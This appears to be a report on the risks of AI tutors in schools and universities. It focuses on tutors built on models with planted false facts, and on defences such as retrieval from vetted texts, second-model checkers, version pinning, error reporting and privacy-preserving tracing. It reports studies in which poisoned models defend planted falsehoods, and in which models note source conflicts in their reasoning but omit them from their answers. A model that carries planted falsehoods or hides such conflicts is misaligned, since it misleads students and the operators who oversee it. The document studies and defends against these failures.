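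Current models rarely fail on written school mathematics of this kind, so a university should not judge a new tutor by the 50% error rate. Students can still use a better model as a crutch, because a correct answer is as easy to copy as a wrong one.

#### Hamilton County

A much larger trial in Tennessee tested a tutor designed to avoid that problem. In March 2026, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues gave more than 6,000 pupils in grades 6 to 8 a mathematics program with videos, exercises and worked solutions (*Making AI Tutoring Productive*, 2026). Half the pupils, chosen at random, also got an AI tutor that offered hints and led them through their mistakes step by step. A random half of all the pupils, chosen independently of who got the tutor, had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on.

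Pupils with the AI tutor worked more slowly and completed fewer questions, but they got more of them right and recovered from mistakes in fewer attempts. The three-in-a-row rule alone raised the share of pupils who got three in a row by almost 29 percentage points, but it had no clear effect on a test one week later. Pupils who had both the rule and the tutor scored about three points higher on the matching test question than pupils who had only the rule. The researchers call this gain marginally significant. It was small, about the same size as the effect of the practice itself.

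The program marked every answer, so a pupil who followed a wrong hint would usually find out within a minute. The result may not apply to students using a history tutor without a marking program, because they wouldn't get that feedback.

#### The wider evidence

AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a Stanford University review, covers 1,686 papers on AI in education. Only 52 of them, about 3%, gave strong evidence of cause and effect. Most of the new studies of students took place in universities, not schools. From the 52 studies, Walker, Fesler and colleagues found that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand material than when it does the work for them, though neither use consistently improves learning. Students often enjoyed learning with AI even when it didn't help them learn more.

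Pooled averages from other researchers are more favorable but deserve less trust. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of 39 statistical summaries of research on AI in education. All 39 found benefits, but the audit found serious flaws in the research.

Students also often don't use the tutors they get. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) describes a two-year trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the nonprofit Khan Academy, in 18 middle schools. The median student wrote to it on only a third of the days they practiced.

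The average result of a trial, like a benchmark score, can hide rare errors. The Stanford review sorts its studies by outcomes such as literacy, numeracy and well-being, and a false belief about one fact would hardly affect any of them.

### Planted facts in a tutor

No one appears to have published a trial of a tutor built on a tampered model. Li's study of a statistics chatbot comes closest, because the researchers chose the chatbot's errors in advance and it presented them as ordinary facts. But they put the errors in the practice topics of a single session, where learners would meet them, so a false claim planted in a tampered model would probably be harder to catch.

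Students can miss a tutor's wrong answer because it sounds plausible. They mostly check an answer when it clashes with something they know, and few know anything about, for example, the chemistry of Roman concrete.

Students are also less likely to suspect a wrong answer when wrong answers are rare. Steinbach's learners may have become suspicious because the feedback was wrong every time. If a tutor has been right about Caesar, the Senate and the aqueducts, a student has no such reason to doubt what it says about concrete, and each correct answer adds to her trust.

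When a tutor gives the same wrong answer every time, a student can't catch it with the easiest checks, which are asking again and comparing notes with classmates. An ordinary slip may disappear when she asks again, and the change in the answer alerts her. A planted falsehood comes back each time, and her classmates get it too. Ordinary models also make some consistent errors. Deutsch and Oca gave GPT-5.1 screenshots of 20 mechanics questions, 100 times each, and on two of them it chose the same wrong answer every time.

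Challenging the tutor may not help either. ChatGPT changed its answer as soon as a student supplied the correct mean. But a model with a plausible false fact planted in it may defend that fact, as in the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, and leave the student more convinced of the error.

Suppose 60 students in a course ask about Roman concrete. At the rate in Li's experiment, nine would report the error. The real number would probably be lower, because the tutor's users get no bonus and nobody has told them to expect mistakes. Even a few reports would help whoever runs the service, but they would come too late for students who had already put the claim in their notes.

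### Subject, age and stage of learning

How easily students catch an error depends first on whether they can check the answer themselves. In mathematics they can put the result back into the problem, and in programming they can run the code. Even then, some believe the tutor. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes an exercise that the researchers chose because GPT-3.5 would get it wrong. One participant gave up after the chatbot eventually said that the faulty code had no errors and that the exercise therefore had no solution. The chatbot assured others that their program would work when the test software had just shown that it didn't.

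Mistakes are harder to catch in language learning. Knight, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une explication*, warn that AI feedback to language learners can fail in ways that even teachers have trouble detecting. A typical danger is a wrong explanation of a correct sentence, because nothing in the sentence would make the learner doubt the explanation. To check an answer in history, a student has to find and read a reliable source, which takes far longer than asking the tutor.

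Young children are less able to make such checks, and their tutors may see less of what they are doing. In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026), children built programs in Scratch, a visual programming language, while Google's Gemini watched the screen and talked to them. Among 1,170 classroom responses, Gemini missed an existing mistake in 371 and recognized one, at least vaguely, in 184, so it overlooked about two of every three mistakes. It assured one child that the blocks were nested correctly when they weren't. In the pilot, Gemini had missed only 8 of 45 mistakes, so a school that relied on a small trial would have greatly underestimated how often it missed mistakes in the classroom.

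Langreo (2026) reports in *Harvard Taps 5,000 Studies to Show How AI Helps or Hinders Learning* that the effects of AI differ with a child's age and the skill involved. Most of the strong evidence comes from university students, so it may be a poor guide for primary schools.

The stage of learning matters as well. Li suggests that students avoid chatbots when they first meet a concept and use them later, for instance to prepare for a test. But some of the better results in the Stanford review came from studies of American college students who used chatbots to learn unfamiliar material. In one of those studies, the gain was still there a week later.

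The two findings are compatible. Beginners have the most to learn and are the least able to recognize a bad explanation, so they benefit most from an accurate tutor and are harmed most by an inaccurate one. Li's advice is sound for a chatbot whose answers nobody has checked. A university that has tested the tutor on every fact in the syllabus has a better case for letting beginners use it on those topics. On other topics, students should learn the basics from a lecture or textbook before asking the tutor.

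### Where a teacher's check helps

Teachers can do the most good by checking material before students see it. In an older experiment described by The Hechinger Report, researchers recruited 274 adults to solve mathematics problems and showed a third of them ChatGPT's solutions as hints, after removing the wrong ones. These adults improved by 17%, compared with less than 12% for those who got hints from human tutors, and people without hints hardly improved. One round of checking was enough because everyone given ChatGPT's hints saw the same fixed set.

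Every conversation with an AI tutor is different, so someone would have to check each message to catch wrong answers. In one study in the Stanford review, human tutors reviewed every AI message before the student saw it. A school might manage that for a small group of struggling pupils, but the University of Münster could not, because it handles up to 1.66 million requests in a day.

Teachers also stop checking carefully when a tool is usually right. In another study that Walker and colleagues reviewed, secondary teachers in Turkey used an AI tool mainly to produce teaching materials and accepted them with little revision. Achievement fell among students of the weaker teachers, though the study can't show that the lack of revision caused this. A historian who has to approve 500 correct paragraphs about Rome may well miss the error in the one about methane. She will do better with a short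 list of doubtful claims to check, such as the answers on which the tutor and its base model disagree.

Teachers can also catch a tutor's errors when they read work that students have done without it. One strange sentence about concrete looks like one student's misunderstanding, but if the same sentence turns up in twelve exam papers, the teacher should ask where the students got it.

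## Running the model: sources, monitoring and correction

Students can learn a false statement from an AI tutor and repeat it in exams before anyone notices the error. The operator can make this less likely by giving the model reliable texts to answer from and having a second system check its answers. If a false answer still reaches students, the operator has to notice it, stop the model from repeating it and tell the people who received it.

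### Answering from documents

In retrieval, software finds documents that match a question, adds them to the prompt and asks the model to answer from them, as Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) explain in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*. A university can use its own textbooks and lecture notes instead of the web. The software cuts them into passages. An embedding model, such as the E5 Mistral 7B that the GWDG runs, then turns each passage into a row of numbers. The embedding model does the same with the question, and the software picks the passages whose numbers are most similar to the question's.

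If each text were represented by only two numbers, a question about concrete might be (0.8, 0.6), a passage on concrete (0.6, 0.8) and a passage on the Senate (0.96, −0.28). Multiplying the question's numbers by the corresponding numbers for each passage and adding the results gives 0.96 for the concrete passage and 0.60 for the Senate passage. The concrete passage goes into the prompt because it has the higher score.

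The model may still contain a planted claim that contradicts the passage. Slocum and colleagues tested this by giving their fine-tuned models an invented web search result that described the true facts in detail. The models then gave the planted answer much less often, although they had mostly kept repeating the same falsehoods when argued with. The true account had the least effect in the system prompt and the most as a search result.

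However, false search results misled the unmodified model about as strongly as true ones corrected the tampered models. The models followed whatever text they were given, so retrieval protects students only if the documents in the library are accurate.

Jeripity Venkata (2026) measured this in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* by asking five models 450 questions, mostly about films and books, and adding a sentence with a wrong answer. The last two columns of the table come from a smaller set of 100 questions.

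| Model | Followed the document when it came with the question | Followed it after first giving its own answer | Followed it when told to use only the document | Followed it when told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
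| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |

Here the document was wrong, but a tampered model given a correct textbook page would probably behave similarly. If the tutor has already given the methane story and a student then pastes in the correct page, a model like DeepSeek V3 may change its answer only about half the time, so the software should fetch the page before the model first answers.

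Well-known facts were harder to override. Llama 4 Maverick followed the document on 95% of the most obscure questions and 72% of the best-known ones. A claim planted with thousands of documents may behave more like a well-known fact, but this study did not test that.

#### When the library is wrong

In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 2,250 questions, supplying texts they had altered to contain errors. The model answered 63.0% correctly, and 73.5% when told to override the text wherever it conflicted with established facts. In a worst-case test, where the text asserted a popular misconception, accuracy fell to 15.0%.

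Instructing the model to override its documents makes sense when the model is reliable and the documents are doubtful. If the model has been tampered with and the textbook is good, the instruction could do harm, because the model might replace a correct statement in the textbook with the planted falsehood. A university that has vetted its texts more thoroughly than its model should tell the model to answer only from the texts, and to say so when they don't contain the answer.

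Students would be safer if the tutor mentioned such conflicts, but models usually don't. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five models convincing false documents on questions that each model could answer correctly without help. The models mostly adopted the false answer, and only about a third of the responses flagged the conflict. Gemini and the two open-weight models often mentioned it in their written reasoning but left it out of the answer. An institution that runs its own model can see that reasoning, so it could use a program to search for signs of a conflict and add a warning to the answer.

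#### When the model does not read the page

Some systems let the model search and decide which pages to open. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested this with facts that had changed since the models' training, such as which club a footballer plays for. Google's Gemma 4 31B accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims when it had to find the page itself, and it had not opened a page in any of those 14 cases. When the researchers put the same page in the prompt, it accepted none. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b accepted 11 of 47 outdated claims when it had to find the page and 1 of 50 when the page was in the prompt.

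The smallest model, Qwen3 8B, still accepted 8 of 49 outdated claims with the correct page in its prompt. In these failures, the new club often ranked above the old one partway through the upper layers but fell below it in the last few. A university that runs a model of this size cannot assume that a correct page in the prompt will prevent the model from accepting outdated claims.

In the supplement to their poisoning study, however, Alber and colleagues report that adding abstracts from the medical database PubMed did not significantly reduce a poisoned model's harmful answers. The test was weak, since it used only nine different abstracts and a small model not trained to follow instructions.

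### How far a citation helps

A tutor that uses retrieval can name its source, and students tend to take that as proof that the answer is right. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough for the purpose. If the software links each answer to a passage in the university's own library, the source certainly exists, but it is much less certain to support the answer.

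In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) checked 761,495 citations from ten models that could search the web. In 30.6% of cases, the model's sentence distorted the cited page or made a claim that wasn't on it. The rate ranged from 12.3% to 44.9% depending on the model. In 27.1% of cases, the source was an unsuitable type for the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical question. Models that reported their sources faithfully tended to choose worse ones. A curated library removes most of the problem of unsuitable sources, but the model can still misreport a good textbook.

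Older results are similar. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which about 30% of GPT-4o's statements lacked support from their sources, even with web search. It also cites work by van Dort and Heuss that helps explain this. They found that whether a model attaches a citation is separate from whether the cited passage produced the statement.

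The failures can be worse in law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) examined 5,140 citations by 15 models. Only 53.2% were correct, while 45.2% pointed to a real law that did not support the claim and 1.6% pointed to a law that did not exist. A student who checked only whether each law existed would have caught almost none of the errors.

Walters and colleagues found far lower rates, between 1.0% and 9.4% of answers, but they counted a citation as unfaithful only if the page contradicted the answer. The cited page contradicted 27 of the 33 outdated answers and 6 of the 694 current ones, so reading the source would have exposed most of the outdated answers. Few students will search a 40-page chapter for one sentence, so the tutor should show the exact passage next to its answer.

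### Second checks

An operator can also have another system check each answer before the student sees it. A second language model is the easiest option to set up, but such models vary widely in quality. In the Colombian study, a model with a marking rubric assessed whether the cited laws supported the claims. It agreed with a three-person legal team in 91% of cases and never rejected a citation that the team had accepted.

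*GhostCite* (2026) had 13 models judge 100 references, half of them valid. Even with web search, their average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The best model, ERNIE, rejected all 50 invalid references but also 44 of the 50 valid ones. The legal checker had a rubric, which may explain much of the difference. A tutor's checker should likewise get the relevant textbook passage.

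#### Why the checker should come from another family

If the error came from the original developer, as with DeepSeek's slant, a checker built on the same base model has probably inherited it. If someone planted the error when modifying the model, the original base model could catch it, but the modified model would be poor at checking its own output. Slocum and colleagues tried telling their fine-tuned models that another model had written the false text, but this helped them find the error only moderately, and only in some cases.

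Chen, Qian and colleagues offer a further hint that a model may be more easily convinced by false texts from its own model family. False texts written by Gemini misled Gemini itself in 37% of cases. Three Claude models answered between 76% and 79% of the same questions correctly, though Claude may simply be better at this task.

A checker from a different model family still isn't fully independent of the tutor. Walters and colleagues compared the questions that one OpenAI model got wrong with the failures of other models. For seven of nine types of failure, the other models' odds of failing were 1.8 to 6.5 times as high on the questions that the OpenAI model got wrong. Suppose a checker errs on 10% of the questions that the tutor gets right. If its odds of failing are four times as high on the questions that the tutor gets wrong, it will miss 31% of the tutor's errors.

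#### Checking against a database

A curated database avoids this problem because it does not share a model's training. The medical filter described earlier caught about 92% of harmful passages. However, the scores in the supplement imply that it also flagged about 22% of the harmless passages in one version of the test and 56% in the other.

At the lower rate, a tutor that gives 20 wrong answers in 1,000 would set off about 19 justified alarms and 216 false ones. No teacher can read them all, so the response to an alarm has to take little effort. For instance, the tutor could show the textbook passage instead of its own answer.

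The tested version of the filter also used GPT-4 to pick out the medical terms. A university that chose a local model for privacy would have to use another local model for this step.

An alarm is more useful if it identifies which sentence may be wrong. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* notes that answers based on retrieval can still contain false statements, and proposes checking each claim in an answer separately. The tutor could then remove one false claim about methane and keep four correct ones about lime.

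### Keeping the tested version in place

Testing before launch applies only to the setup that was tested. To keep that setup, the operator has to pin the version, which means recording exactly what is running and preventing automatic updates. The record should include the hashes of the model files, the precision, the chat template, the system prompt, the temperature, the release of the serving software and the state of the document library.

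According to the GWDG's user guide, its team regularly updates the list of models on Chat AI, and users can change the system prompt and temperature. This is convenient for a general service, but a course tutor built on one should fix these settings and specify one exact model version.

After any change to the setup, the operator should rerun the fixed set of questions from the original test. The 6,000 prompts for the ancient-history syllabus took five hours, so the test can run overnight. Some answers will change by chance, and running the old setup twice shows how many. If 12 of 2,000 facts get a different result between two runs of the old setup, but 45 do after a software update, the update has probably changed something. A historian should then read the 45 answers before students see the new version.

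Printing a short version label under every answer also helps. A student's screenshot then shows which setup produced the answer, and the university doesn't have to store anything about the student.

### What six reports mean

A fixed set of questions can't cover everything that students ask, so the operator also needs their reports. These are always an undercount. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, learners reported about 15% of the chatbot's errors. If that rate applies and six reports arrive, the estimate is:

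wrong answers ≈ 6 / 0.15 = 40

Six is a small number, so chance alone leaves a 95% range of roughly 15 to 87 wrong answers. The reporting rate is even less certain, and at 5% the same six reports would suggest 120 wrong answers. Having no reports is also weak evidence of accuracy, since at a 15% reporting rate, 18 wrong answers would produce no reports about 5% of the time.

Reports work better against a falsehood that the model repeats every time. If each student who hears the methane story has a 15% chance of reporting it, the first report comes on average from about the seventh student. At 3%, it comes from about the 33rd. The operator should therefore respond to even one report by asking the model the question several times in different wordings. If the false answer keeps coming back, the operator need not wait for a second report.

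### Withdrawing a version

Once staff have confirmed a serious false answer, they should take that version of the model out of use and return to the last one that passed its tests. Those tests did not include the question that produced the false answer, so the earlier version may have the same fault. Staff should ask it that question before switching back, and add the question to the fixed test set permanently.

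If every available version has the fault, for example because it came with the base model, the operator can add a passage with the correct account to the library as a temporary repair. The search results in the experiment by Slocum and colleagues suggest that this would often work, but the repair depends on the software finding the passage each time. For a fact that matters in an exam or on a hospital ward, it is safer to block the topic until a different model is ready.

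The false answer may also persist outside the chat. At the University of Münster, for example, the model's output can end up in web pages, translations and course materials. Staff can search these for the false claim without reading anyone's conversations. Students' notes are harder to correct because the university first has to know which students to tell.

### Privacy and tracing

The GWDG guarantees that its Chat AI service stores no chat histories or other user data on GWDG systems, apart from exceptions such as data that users deliberately save with a feature called Arcana. Conversations stay in the user's browser, where the user can export or delete them.

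This protects people well. A student can ask about an illness or a conflict with a professor, and no intruder or curious administrator can find the conversation on the GWDG's servers. But if six students reported the methane story, the GWDG would have no record of the other 34 or so wrong answers and no way to contact the people who got them.

A service that keeps logs could contact them, but those logs would be a sensitive archive. Sadeddine and colleagues note that in Europe the service would also need a legal basis for processing personal data. Several arrangements lie between these two.

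| Arrangement | What it allows after a fault | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| No logs, and a notice to everyone on the course | Reaching everyone who may have seen the false answer | Any count of the false answers, and the attention of readers whom most notices don't concern |
| Logs of answers without names | Counting the false answers, dating the first one and searching for others | Contact with the recipients, and some privacy, because answers can repeat personal details from the question |
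| Logs under code numbers, with the list of names held by another office | Writing to exactly the people affected | The guarantee that nothing is stored, since anyone who gets both files can identify every student |
| Logs only for volunteers | Studying complete conversations | Coverage of everyone else, who may use the tutor differently |
| Histories in the browser, which checks them against a published list of false claims | Warning the people affected without learning who they are | Deleted histories, conversations on other devices, and any count of the false answers |

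The browser check would suit a service like Chat AI, which already keeps conversations on the user's device. The check would need to recognize the claim in different wordings, and users would have to trust that the browser sends nothing back.

For a history course with 60 students, the university can send a notice to everyone and doesn't need logs. The notice should quote the false sentence alongside the correct one, so that students can search their notes for the false one. A nursing school has a stronger case for keeping logs that identify students by code number, because a student might act on a wrong dose before reading a general notice.

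A school that keeps logs has to decide when to delete them. Deleting them after 30 days limits the damage from a leak, but an error that first shows up in exam papers may come from something the tutor wrote three months earlier.
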